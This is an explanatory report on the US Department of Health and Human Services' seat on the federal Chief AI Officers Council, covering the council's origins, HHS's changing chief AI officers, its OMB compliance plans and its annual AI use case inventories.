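# The US Department of Health and Human Services and the Federal Chief AI Officers Council

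## The council and HHS's seat on it

The Chief AI Officers Council is where the officials responsible for artificial intelligence at US federal agencies coordinate their work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, convenes and chairs it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is a member. HHS runs Medicare, oversees Medicaid, regulates drugs and medical devices, and pays for much of the country's medical research. It does most of this through divisions such as the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

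An agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) is responsible for the agency's own use of AI and represents the agency on the council. OMB's AI memoranda cover AI that an agency develops, buys or runs, but not the rules it writes for others. At HHS, they therefore don't cover the FDA's regulation of AI in medical devices.

An AI use case inventory is an agency's annual list of its uses of AI, which it sends to OMB and publishes. A compliance plan is the public document in which an agency tells OMB how it will follow the current AI memorandum. OMB's 2024 memorandum required extra safeguards for rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI, broadly uses where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025, a single category, high-impact AI, replaced both. Minimum practices are the safeguards an agency must apply to AI in these categories, or else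 stop using it.

### From executive order to first meeting

President Biden called for the council in Section 10.1(a) of Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The Federal Register published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It gave the Director of OMB 60 days to convene an interagency council on AI in agencies' programs and operations, excluding national security systems. The OMB Director would chair the council, and the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would be vice chair. The members were to be, at a minimum, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, which are the 24 largest in government and include HHS. Until an agency had a permanent CAIO who satisfied OMB's forthcoming guidance, an official at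 about Assistant Secretary level would represent it.

OMB held the first meeting on December 12, 2023, according to the law firm Akin's *OMB Kicks Off First Chief AI Officers Council Meeting* (2023), about two weeks before the deadline. For the council's start, 2023 is a better date than 2024, which some later accounts give, because Akin's notice gives the date of the meeting itself and the trade publication MeriTalk reported in 2024 that OMB and OSTP had convened the CAIOs regularly "since December".

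The council is therefore older than the memorandum that defined its members' jobs. The order required OMB to consult the council while writing its guidance, and gave it 150 days. OMB's director issued the guidance as memorandum M-24-10 on the last of those days, March 28, 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) required every agency to designate a CAIO within 60 days. HHS thus belonged to a body that OMB had to consult on the rules, but it is hard to say how much influence this gave HHS. OMB had already published a draft on November 1, 2023, six weeks before the council first met, so the council could only have affected the revision. OMB published its response to comments from the public, but there is no known equivalent for comments made in the council.

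Under Section 3(b)(ii)(H) of M-24-10, the CAIO's duties included representing the agency on the council. At a large agency, the CAIO had to hold a post in the Senior Executive Service or at a similar level, and served as vice chair of the agency's internal AI Governance Board, under the Deputy Secretary. The agency had to tell OMB within 30 days if a new person took the post or it became vacant.

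Section 4(e) set out the council's work. As Young put it, OMB would coordinate agencies' use of AI "through an interagency council", and this would include at a minimum:

- promoting shared templates and formats;
- sharing best practices and lessons learned, for instance on involving affected communities and responding to AI incidents that may have harmed someone;
- sharing technical resources for the risk management practices, such as those for testing and monitoring;
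- highlighting exemplary uses of AI for other agencies to adopt.

Section 4(e) lists things to share but gives the council no power to make rules or approve an agency's AI. The binding instructions came from OMB. An agency could take part by contributing a template or by taking one for its own use, which require very different amounts of effort.

MeriTalk reported that OMB had named Clare Martorana, the Federal Chief Information Officer, as chair of the council and Austin Bonner, a deputy US chief technology officer, as vice chair. The OMB director therefore did not chair the council personally.

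### The change of administration

President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on January 23. M-24-10 stayed in force until April 3, when OMB's new director replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). OMB's memorandum therefore continued to provide for an interagency council for about ten weeks after the order that founded the council was revoked.

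The gap was a bigger problem for the council than for the inventories and compliance plans. Congress had required the inventories in the Advancing American AI Act, and the plans are based on the AI in Government Act of 2020, so HHS owed OMB both documents regardless of who was president. The council was based only on an executive order and a memorandum.

No known public record shows a council meeting between January and April 2025, but the evidence that none took place is also weak, because officials can meet without announcing it. In July 2025 MeriTalk found that the administration had not announced a reconvening of the council or any leaders or members, and OMB did not answer its inquiry. The news page of the CIO Council, a separate body for chief information officers, has no entries between January 15 and September 26, 2025, but another council's meetings would not be expected to appear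 there.

M-25-21 again provided for the council. Section 3(c)(i) gave OMB 90 days, until July 2, 2025, to convene it, and Vought called it the "primary interagency body" for coordinating AI adoption. Much of the text resembles the earlier provisions, including those on coordination across agencies, shared templates and formats, technical resources, exemplary uses, and the exclusion of national security systems.

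The OMB director or a senior OMB official designated by the director chairs the council, as was the practice under Martorana. There is no vice chair, and OSTP is an ordinary member. CAIOs represent the large agencies, whereas the 2023 order named the agency heads as members. The council's tasks now explicitly include helping agencies comply with the memorandum. They no longer include lessons learned, affected communities or AI incidents, and the technical resources are no longer explicitly tied to risk management. The council expires five years after the memorandum, in April 2030, unless the OMB director extends it, whereas the 2023 order set no term.

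The emphasis of the CAIO's job changed too. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) recast CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates" who would no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy". They remained responsible for representing their agencies on AI-related councils and for risk in high-impact uses. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes the shift as one from "governance-led adoption" to "adoption-led governance". That is a fair reading of the memoranda but a less certain account of what happened in the council, because the study drew on policy texts, spending figures and members' careers.

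It is unclear when the new council first met. Three weeks after the 90 days ran out, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 still recommended formalizing it, and as late as June 2026 Denford and colleagues described it as in the early stages of organization. The Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council now has a website. Its *About CAIOC* page repeats the purposes in M-25-21 and names the Federal Chief Information Officer as chair. Its *Leadership & Members* page lists the chair as the "Federal Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer", but the only leader it names is Gregory Barbaccia, with the title of Federal Chief Information Officer. The page also lists 21 member agencies, including HHS, without naming their officials. The list uses the name "Department of War", which the Defense Department adopted in September 2025, so this version dates from then or later.

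### Who held the seat for HHS

HHS had a CAIO well before OMB required one. FedScoop's *HHS names three officials to lead AI, technology and data portfolios* reports that Greg Singleton was the last permanent CAIO under the old arrangement and left the role after the Biden administration required CAIOs to be executive-level officials. The order called for a stand-in at Assistant Secretary level, so someone senior to Singleton may well have represented HHS at the first council meeting on December 12, 2023, though no known attendance list confirms this.

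Micky Tripathi is the first person public records link to HHS's seat on the council. OMB's 2024 roster, as MeriTalk reproduced it, lists Tripathi as the department's acting Chief AI Officer (CAIO), one of four acting officials among the 24 large agencies. Tripathi had led the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the HHS office for electronic health records and data exchange, since 2021.

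On July 25, 2024, HHS moved its technology, data and AI chiefs to ONC from under the Assistant Secretary for Administration, where they had worked alongside the Chief Information Officer (CIO). ONC also became the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, and Tripathi led it as both assistant secretary and national coordinator. Akin's *HHS Reorganizes Technology, Cybsecurity, Data, and AI Strategy and Policy Functions* (2024) reports that HHS set up an Office of the Chief Technology Officer there to oversee the Office of the Chief AI Officer (OCAIO). The CAIO was to set the department's AI strategy and its internal risk and safety policies, and coordinate AI talent and training. Healthcare Dive's *HHS reorganizes technology functions, renames ONC* also lists coordinating HHS's approach to AI in the health care sector, which made the job wider than the one OMB had described.

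The move put the office closer to health policy and further from the department's computer systems. It also put any permanent CAIO below a chief technology officer, who was below an assistant secretary. This hardly mattered while Tripathi, the assistant secretary, was also acting CAIO.

FedScoop reported that Meghan Dierks, previously chief data officer at the health software company Komodo Health and a professor at Harvard Medical School, started as permanent CAIO on December 30, 2024. The administration changed three weeks later. Tripathi's time as national coordinator also ended in January 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Former HHS leader to steer Mayo's AI implementation*. It is unclear when Dierks left, who would have represented HHS on the council for part of early 2025, and whether the council was meeting then.

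On April 30, 2025, Politico reported that HHS had appointed Peter Bowman-Davis as its chief AI officer (CAIO). He was a senior adviser in the office of Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., on leave from Yale University. Politico cited internal documents and one unnamed official. HHS told Politico that it does not comment on personnel matters, according to *HHS taps AI chief* in Becker's Hospital Review. M-25-21 gave agencies until early June to retain or designate a CAIO with "significant expertise in AI" at senior executive level or the equivalent. Bowman-Davis is best treated as the reported holder of the post, and his start and end dates are not firmly established.

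By the end of 2025 the post had passed to Clark Minor, whom HHS identified as acting CAIO when it announced its AI strategy. Minor had joined HHS as CIO in May 2025 after nearly 12 years at the data analytics company Palantir. He now ran both the department's computer systems and its AI policy, which the 2024 reorganization had put in different offices. On March 31, 2026, HHS reversed that reorganization and returned the CAIO, the chief technology officer and the chief data officer to the CIO's office (HHS, 2026).

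Minor left the CIO post soon after that, and David Hong, the principal deputy CIO, became acting CIO in July 2026, according to Jamison (2026), *David Hong Named Acting CIO at HHS After Clark Minor Exit*. Minor was to remain as an adviser. HHS did not respond when MeriTalk asked about the timing, according to its article *HHS CIO Clark Minor Departs*. The change of CIO does not establish who now represents HHS on the council, because the CIO and CAIO posts are separate designations, although Minor had held both. Hong had earlier been an acting chief data and AI officer in part of the Department of Homeland Security, but that does not establish that he became CAIO at HHS.

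### Turnover, attendance and testimony

At least four people, including Bowman-Davis, served as CAIO at HHS between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, two of them in an acting capacity. Other agencies have lost CAIOs too. By October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* had studied 27 departed federal CAIOs. Early in 2026, acting officials also held six of the eight senior positions in the HHS CIO's office, by Jamison's count.

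Turnover like this probably reduced HHS's influence somewhat. The council works by swapping templates and lessons, which is easier when members know each other and remember what they agreed last time. Tripathi, who had held the seat for most of 2024, left before OMB rebuilt the council, and each successor had to start again. HHS may still have taken part during the gaps, since career staff can attend for an absent official and draft or circulate templates, and the passages on the council in the two memoranda contain no attendance rule. An acting official may also have more influence than a permanent one, as Tripathi probably did.

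Denford and colleagues used a commercial directory, Leadership Connect, to identify 17 members of the Biden-era council and nine of its successor. Tripathi is among the 17, and nobody from HHS is among the nine. HHS probably remained a member, and the directory probably missed its representative, because the council's own page lists 21 agencies, including HHS, and nine names cannot cover them all. Six of the nine also appear on OMB's 2024 roster, which suggests either that those officials stayed on or that the directory was out of date.

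A roster can show that OMB counted HHS as a member and, in 2024, whom OMB expected to attend, but not whether that person attended, spoke, offered HHS's work to other agencies or changed anything OMB later issued. Minutes or agendas would help, but no public ones are known for either version of the council.

No HHS CAIO is known to have described a council meeting in an interview, speech or congressional testimony. Their public remarks are about the department. After the 2024 reorganization, Tripathi told FedScoop that filling the three vacant technology posts was "job one", and FedScoop's *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS's new technology-focused assistant secretary* listed department-wide AI policy alongside staffing among Tripathi's first steps. Minor's comments in HHS's March 2026 announcement are about shared platforms, cybersecurity and support for the HHS divisions.

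## What HHS's plans show about shared guidance

HHS has published a compliance plan under each of OMB's two AI memoranda. Together they are the fullest public account of how guidance from outside the department reached the HHS divisions. The OCAIO, then part of Tripathi's office, prepared the *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024). Clark Minor issued the *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) on September 30, 2025, OMB's deadline. Both plans are short and mostly describe what HHS intends to do. HHS wrote them for OMB, so they are better evidence of the guidance it received from OMB than of anything it exchanged with other agencies.

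### How guidance moved in 2024

In memorandum M-24-10, OMB gave each agency 180 days to publish a compliance plan and committed to supplying a template. The template had three main sections, on governance, innovation and risk, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Details Help to Agencies in Publishing AI Compliance Plans*. HHS's plan has the same three sections.

The OCAIO sent HHS's divisions several memoranda that explained the expectations in M-24-10 and started work on duties such as the annual inventory. These memoranda were internal, so it is hard to tell whether the OCAIO adapted OMB's rules to health work or passed them on unchanged.

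The OCAIO also required every division to name a Senior Liaison for AI as its single point of contact. In the first year, the liaisons' main job was to help the OCAIO check, analyze and publish the inventory.

The AI Governance Board was above the liaisons. Young required large agencies to convene such a board within 60 days, by May 27, 2024, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. Some press reports wrongly give the requirement as quarterly. HHS held the board's first meeting in May 2024 and planned another for late fall, which would have met the minimum. HHS called the acting CAIO the board's co-chair, while OMB's term was vice chair, and described the other members only as senior leaders from the divisions.

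In September 2024, the OCAIO was still setting up an AI Community of Practice, where staff across HHS could share what they knew about AI tools, training and procurement. It was also reviewing the AI policies that individual divisions had issued, and it expected to replace or add to some of them. The finished guidance would go out through the community and other internal channels.

The OCAIO also collected inventory entries and existing policies from the divisions. But HHS described no step for receiving guidance from the council or sending it to another agency. It mentioned other agencies mainly as places where HHS staff might go on temporary assignment and as possible partners in AI competitions and hackathons.

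### What HHS kept, dropped and promised again

| Subject | September 2024 plan | September 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Board | Deputy Secretary chairs; first meeting in May 2024 | Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill leads; to meet at least twice a year |
| Contacts in the divisions | A Senior Liaison for AI in each | A group of senior division leaders |
| Knowledge sharing | Community of Practice in preparation; webinars and forums to come | Webinars and forums still to come; no mention of the Community of Practice |
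| Custom-developed code | Open-source release; sharing throughout HHS | Open-source release where possible; sharing across the federal government |
| Generative AI policy | No mention | In development |
| Inventory procedure and taxonomy | Expected | Still expected |
| Waiver procedure | Due in fiscal year 2025 | Due by the end of fiscal year 2026 |
| Procedure for the minimum practices | Due in fiscal year 2025 | No mention of a separate procedure |

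HHS kept the requirement that the board meet at least twice a year, even though Vought had left meeting frequency out of M-25-21. The 2025 plan gives no dates for past meetings, so it is unclear whether the meeting planned for late fall 2024 took place, or whether the board lapsed when the administration changed.

HHS showed the least progress on the standard procedures. It issued its second plan on September 30, 2025, the last day of fiscal year 2025, and wrote there that it would develop the waiver procedure "beginning in FY25, and throughout FY26". It also reused its 2024 sentence about laying the groundwork for better inventory data, with later dates.

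Some of this is excusable, because OMB had replaced the categories that the waiver and risk procedures depended on, and HHS had changed its CAIO more than once. These reasons apply less to the inventory procedure, since OMB had required an inventory throughout. The OCAIO may have had unpublished working drafts, but HHS probably had little finished guidance of its own to offer the council in either year.

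Vought gave agencies 270 days, until December 29, 2025, to develop a generative AI policy, so HHS was not late when it reported that it was developing one.

Code sharing changed more, at least on paper. M-24-10 already required agencies to share custom-developed AI code, including model weights, with the rest of government and the public, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy and security. In a footnote, Young encouraged agencies to share it through the council, an AI Community of Practice run by the General Services Administration (GSA), and the website code.gov. In 2024, HHS planned a public repository, but the practices it promised for its divisions were meant to ensure sharing "throughout HHS".

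In 2025 HHS quoted OMB's requirement to share code across the federal government. It also cited the SHARE IT Act, a law on agencies' custom-developed code, and adopted an "open by default" approach. By then Vought had removed the council from the matching footnote but kept the other two channels, so HHS could meet its code-sharing duty in full without involving the council. Neither plan identifies any code, model or dataset that another agency took from HHS.

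### The Stanford assessment

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) compares how agencies across the government responded to M-24-10. Two Stanford University institutes produced the white paper with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure. It covers 266 agencies and subagencies, using public information up to October 20, 2024.

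The team looked for each agency's CAIO and compliance plan on agency websites, on AI.gov and through search engines. It also examined budget requests and interviewed CAIOs anonymously, citing six interviews in the endnotes. It found 42 compliance plans, plus 13 declarations from agencies that did not use AI covered by the memorandum. To compare the plans, the team inferred OMB's template from their recurring wording. It divided the template into 18 items and 58 indicators, and scored each plan "yes", "partial" or "no" on every indicator.

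All 24 agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act published plans, 19 of them on time. Of these and 11 other large agencies, 86 percent had published a plan or declaration, compared with 12 percent of the agencies required to produce AI plans under a 2019 order. Of the 80 CAIOs the team could identify, 89 percent also held another post. Of the 42 plans, 37 mentioned internal governance bodies, but only 17 addressed code sharing and seven described ways to encourage sharing models and data.

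The white paper does not discuss HHS's plan separately, but some of its findings apply to HHS by elimination. HHS is not among the five large agencies that published late. It also seems to have received credit for identifying the offices on its board, because NASA is the only one of the 24 agencies that Wang and colleagues list as falling short. That scoring was probably generous, since HHS had not named a single office. Nineteen of the 24 agencies had developed internal guidance on generative AI. HHS apparently had not, since its 2024 plan does not mention generative AI.

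These scores measure what agencies wrote down. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess whether the arrangements worked, that their data are a snapshot, and that the CAIOs they interviewed may not be representative. Their counts are also not entirely consistent, since they credit all 24 agencies with a governance body in the main text but list NASA and the Department of Labor in a footnote among those that did not identify one.

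In the interviews, an unnamed CAIO felt there was too little knowledge about AI within the council, one of the few published comments on it from someone likely to have attended. The team concluded that the council might be valuable for CAIOs but that staff, who do much of the implementation, lacked a similar way to coordinate. That slightly overstates the gap, given GSA's community of practice, but the point fits HHS. Its liaisons and planned community would have connected staff with colleagues in other HHS divisions, but not with people doing the same job at other departments, such as Veterans Affairs.

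### Why neither plan names the council

Neither HHS plan names the council. OMB's template explains much of this omission in the 2024 plan. In M-24-10, the passage on the council appears under the heading "Harmonization of Artificial Intelligence Requirements" and aims for consistency among agencies. The template kept that heading but, as Wang and colleagues reconstruct the prompt, asked instead how an agency documented best practices and how it shared and maintained them "across the agency". HHS responded by describing its policy review and its Community of Practice.

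HHS clearly worked from the template. Another prompt was for the criteria an agency would use to decide whether a use case that "previously met the exclusion criteria" should be added to the public inventory. HHS repeated that phrase and much of the sentence around it but gave no criteria.

The Department of State treated harmonization in the same way. Its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Graviss, 2024) describes an internal website where employees could find AI policies, training and tools. Other agencies' accounts of governance also focus on internal bodies. GSA's *AI compliance plan* (2025) describes a governance board and an AI Safety Team, while OPM, the government's personnel agency, had a board and an advisory group for its CAIO (OPM, 2024).

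But agencies could mention the council when answering the template's question about whether their governance body would consult external experts, because OMB counted people from other agencies as external. Graviss answered by naming the council, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI Safety Institute as sources of advice that State's governance bodies consulted case by case. According to Wang and colleagues, 19 of the 24 large agencies indicated that they would consult outside experts. HHS's plan does not mention outside advice to its board. For help in deciding which uses affected rights or safety, HHS mentioned OMB's guidance, available best practices and "experts in HHS".

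The form explains why HHS's answer on harmonization focuses on the department itself, but HHS also did not mention the council in the obvious place. This omission may mean little, because HHS's plan is about half the length of State's and answers several other prompts only briefly. State did not describe any advice it had received from the council. An agency could attend every council meeting and have no reason to mention that in a compliance plan.

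The 2025 plan has no harmonization section. M-25-21 covers the council under federal governance bodies, separately from individual agencies' duties, so OMB's new template probably had no question about it. HHS cited the White House's AI Action Plan, but not its recommendation on the council.

### Templates and guidance from outside HHS

The only shared template HHS is known to have used is OMB's compliance plan template. Promoting shared templates is one of the council's tasks, and CAIOs may well have discussed this one at the council. But Young assigned it to OMB, and there is no known evidence that the council drafted it or that HHS commented on it.

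The position was similar in 2025, when Vought made OMB responsible for the templates for both compliance plans and AI strategies. He also widened the council's task from promoting shared templates to developing them. The council's About page lists no templates, though members could be exchanging drafts by email or on internal government sites. No known template or guidance document can be traced to the council and to HHS as a contributor.

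The outside guidance that HHS acknowledged came from individual agencies. HHS used OMB's instructions for the inventory. In 2025 it pointed staff to annual training from OMB and GSA and planned to incorporate NIST's cybersecurity controls for AI. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, also dated September 30 but announced in December, adds that the department had modeled its internal risk guidance on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. HHS was also using AI tools supplied through GSA.

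One phrase in the 2025 compliance plan is weak evidence of a wider exchange. HHS wrote that its board and division leaders combined direction from the administration, "other federal agencies" and HHS leadership with ideas from the divisions. In the strategy, issued the same day, HHS used nearly the same sentence but named only the administration and the HHS Office of the Secretary as sources of direction.

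The strategy names the council once, on its second-to-last numbered page. HHS wrote that it "will partner across government through the Chief AI Officer Council" and work with partners such as the Departments of Commerce and Veterans Affairs to develop evaluations. This is the clearest link between HHS and the council in the department's planning documents, but it describes future work and gives no product, date or responsible office. Commerce and Veterans Affairs are both on the council's membership list, so the evaluations could become council work, but HHS could just as easily develop them with the two departments directly.

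## What the AI use case inventories show

The AI use case inventories are a rough record of what HHS's divisions were doing with AI, but a better one than the compliance plans. They also show limited coordination, in which OMB designs a form and every agency fills it in.

### How a use gets onto the list

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), dated August 14, set the procedure for that year's inventory. According to HHS, the OCAIO led the work with help from the divisions' Senior Liaisons. By December 16, HHS had to complete an online OMB form for each AI use and then post a machine-readable file of every use it could release. OMB combined the agencies' lists into one file on the code-sharing site GitHub.

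OMB defined a use case as a "specific scenario" in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. A planned use counted as soon as the agency had put money or other resources into it or approved a formal plan. Agencies had to keep retired uses from earlier inventories on the list and mark them as no longer in use. If an agency was unsure whether to include an entry, it was supposed to include it.

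Each inventory entry describes a scenario, so one piece of software can appear in several entries. HHSGPT appears at least three times in HHS's 2024 list. The Office of the Chief Information Officer listed it as in acquisition or development. The Office of the Assistant Secretary for Health listed its use of an HHSGPT pilot for writing and editing as in operation, and a possible version for one of its own offices as initiated. It also listed presentations and technical assistance on how HIV.gov uses generative AI as a use in operation, though that entry seems to describe talking about AI more than using it.

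OMB excluded national security systems, the intelligence community and most research and development from the inventories. The research exclusion matters most at HHS, because of NIH. A research use still had to be listed if it significantly influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement to move into agency operations. Software that only follows human-written rules did not count as AI. HHS could withhold an entry from the public on legal grounds, such as an exemption from disclosure law, but not because the use was internal or embarrassing.

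Every entry needed basic details such as the AI use's purpose, expected benefits, outputs and stage of development. For some stages, OMB also asked about contracts, personal data, custom code, security authorization and how long staff had waited for developer tools. Rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses had further questions about risk. HHS described the information on data, IT infrastructure and internal governance as new that year.

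### From 163 uses to 271

HHS published its 2024 inventory on the day it was due. It listed 271 AI uses, up 66 percent from 163 in 2023. Of these, 59 were initiated, 57 were in acquisition or development, 35 were in implementation and assessment, 104 (38 percent) were in operation and maintenance, and 16 were retired.

HHS warned at the time that its use cases varied in size and stage. In its 2025 AI strategy, however, it called all 271 "active or planned implementations of AI", including 16 that had already ended.

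Chatbots were a large part of the growth. Government Executive's *HHS’ 2024 AI use case inventory shows move toward internal chatbots* counted more than two dozen chatbot entries, up from seven in 2023. One was an early effort to help people apply for grants. Seven others, five in operation and two in implementation, were for ChatCDC, an internal CDC chatbot that staff could use to extract information from long texts, write code and edit documents. HHS's total rose by 108 uses, and ChatCDC accounts for seven of them.

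Other entries were closer to public health. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites an HHS effort to help contain poliovirus by extracting information on outbreaks from publications.

### The 2025 count

HHS posted its 2025 inventory in late January 2026 as two files, one for individual uses and one for common commercial uses. OMB's government-wide file lists 3,611 individual uses, including 447 from HHS, the most of any agency, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The HHS count rose 65 percent.

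HHS's 447 AI uses include retired ones, so Government Executive was wrong to call them "active". *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent rebuild of OMB's file, includes 314 retired uses in its total of 3,611 and counts HHS's 447 the same way. The figures for individual divisions, which come from a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*, also include retired uses.

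| Division | 2024 total | 2025 total | Pre-deployment | Pilot | Deployed | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 82 | 124 | 35 | 21 | 48 | 20 |
| CDC | 55 | 103 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 8 |
| CMS | 41 | 73 | 40 | 14 | 16 | 3 |
| FDA | 27 | 67 | 13 | 12 | 42 | 0 |

Fierce Healthcare printed the stage figures as percentages, but they must be counts, because the NIH figures add up to 124, the number of NIH uses given in Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). The 2024 totals for CDC, CMS and FDA are calculated from the growth rates Fierce Healthcare gives.

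These four divisions had at least 31 retired uses between them, so HHS had at most 416 current or planned uses in 2025, compared with 255 in 2024. That is growth of at most 63 percent, close to the rate with retired uses included. Nearly all the growth was in these four divisions, while the rest of HHS went from 66 uses to 80.

FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reports that more than half of the 2025 entries were in pre-deployment or pilot. These include a Health Resources and Services Administration project for an AI agent to help answer freedom of information requests. The Office for Civil Rights was piloting ChatGPT to explain legal concepts in plain language and find patterns in court rulings that affect Medicaid services. It listed "staffing shortages" as the problem the pilot was meant to solve.

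The total was lower than HHS had expected. In its compliance plan of September 30, 2025, HHS wrote that it "may nearly double" its reported uses, which would have meant about 540. The AI strategy, announced in December, came close with a projection of about 70 percent growth, or roughly 460 uses.

Some of the gap may come from a change in the rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report 20 common kinds of AI use collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and generating code, unless a use was high-impact. In 2024, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, another HHS division, had separate entries for "Document drafting and editing" and "Document summarization". Both could now go in the second file. HHS hasn't explained the difference, so it is unclear how many uses moved.

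The count could also have risen because OMB now explicitly required agencies to list research meant to develop particular AI applications for their own use. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting, including of research, rather than any major change in actual use. Fuller reporting may also explain a little of NIH's growth, but nothing on the scale of NASA's.

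### How one total gives two growth rates

The government-wide total is easy to misread because different totals have been published for the same 2024 inventory. In December 2024, FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* reported 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By January 23, 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, including some that reported late.

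| Base for 2024 | 2025 total | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,757 (December 2024) | 3,611 | 106% |
| 2,133 (January 23, 2025) | 3,611 | 69% |

The later count is the better base because it is more complete. The Department of Justice's uses probably account for most of the difference. Justice reported 240 uses, 124 of them rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and the total number of such uses rose by exactly 124 between the two dates.

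Government Executive used the earlier base and reported that federal use had more than doubled. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) mixed the two bases, calling 3,611 "more than double" 2,133, though the increase is 69 percent. Even that figure overstates the growth in new AI, because NASA alone added 407 entries. Without NASA in either year, the growth is 51 percent.

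HHS's own growth rate doesn't have this problem, since its 2024 figure was 271 on both dates.

### How accurate the inventories are

Complaints about the inventories predate the council. Stanford researchers found that nearly half of the agencies they checked, including some that demonstrably used machine learning, had published no inventory. HHS has an inventory file for fiscal year 2022 on its website, so if it was ever one of these agencies, it was only briefly.

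GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* on December 12, 2023, the day the council first met. It found incomplete or inaccurate data in the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it examined, including HHS. Some inventories lacked required details, such as the stage of development, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that HHS add the missing information and bring its data into line with the inventory instructions, and HHS agreed. In July 2024 the recommendation was still open, and GAO had received no update from HHS.

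FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports* noted that the outlet's own reporting and the Stanford research had found similar problems. These findings concern agencies in general and don't establish what was wrong at HHS.

OMB's 2024 instructions addressed several of these faults by giving agencies one form with set choices for many answers, making the stage of development a basic field, and specifying which kinds of automation were not AI. These changes should have made omissions easier to spot. But two offices could still describe the same tool differently, and OMB still depended on agencies to identify their own uses of AI.

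Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who studies the inventories, told FedScoop that HHS's 2025 inventory was among the more detailed that year. But many fields were blank, and only one entry gave the location of a privacy impact assessment, the public document agencies must produce for technology that collects personally identifiable information.

HHS also left out the identifying codes that would let readers track a use case from one year to the next. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) lists HHS among several agencies that did so. The omission makes the data worse, but OMB's instructions for both years allowed agencies to remove the codes from the public version.

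Without the codes, a change of title can make an old use look new. In 2024, the Administration for Children and Families listed a tool for "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions". Notices of concern are reports about the safety of children who have left the government's care. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry called "Structuring Notice of Concern Data". FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* compared the two and could not establish whether they were the same use.

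### What a count leaves out

The number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI HHS uses. In September 2025, HHS gave all its employees access to ChatGPT, which probably changed daily work more than dozens of pilots did. Under OMB's rules, ordinary drafting with such a tool could appear as a single line in the file of common commercial uses, however many people did it. By Brookings' count, only 20 percent of HHS's individual uses in 2025 were in the health and medical category, so the total is also a poor measure of AI in patient care.

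The inventories contain even less information about quality. OMB asked for expected benefits but had no field for measured results, though a few entries include them. The CDC's entry for a pilot of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports, cites an internal study in which 94 percent of prompts produced successful, high-quality reports. This result is encouraging, but the CDC was assessing its own pilot.

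OMB required answers about risk practices only for uses in its riskier categories, which included at most four HHS entries in 2024 and two in 2025. The lack of safety information for the other entries is not evidence that those uses were safe or unsafe.

### Sharing uses between agencies

Agencies were required to share their inventories with one another before the council existed. According to GAO, this requirement dates from a 2020 executive order and was meant to improve coordination on common uses. OMB's 2024 instructions told agencies to coordinate the sharing of use cases through the council "and other interagency bodies, as appropriate". The 2025 instructions have no such passage.

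HHS's December 2024 announcement came close to describing this kind of sharing. It described a plan to use the inventory to "engage our sister agencies" and work with them to share "their AI code, models, and data". The announcement came from an office within HHS, so "sister agencies" may have meant other HHS divisions rather than other departments. It did not mention the council.

The inventories make sharing easier. An official at Veterans Affairs who wanted a grants chatbot could find the one at HHS in OMB's file and write to the public contact address. But OMB did not ask in either year's form whether a use had come from another agency, so an HHS tool that spread through the council would look the same in the inventories as one that each agency had built alone. The closest question, which OMB asked in 2024 and dropped in 2025, was how a project reused existing tools, data products and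 internally developed AI infrastructure.

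## How HHS applied the rules for AI affecting rights and safety

In 2024, HHS put four of its 271 AI uses in the categories that required extra safeguards, and in 2025 it put two of 447 in them. These numbers are low for a department that works on health, benefits and child welfare. The published data partly support two possible explanations, that HHS uses AI mostly for low-stakes tasks and that it read OMB's rules narrowly.

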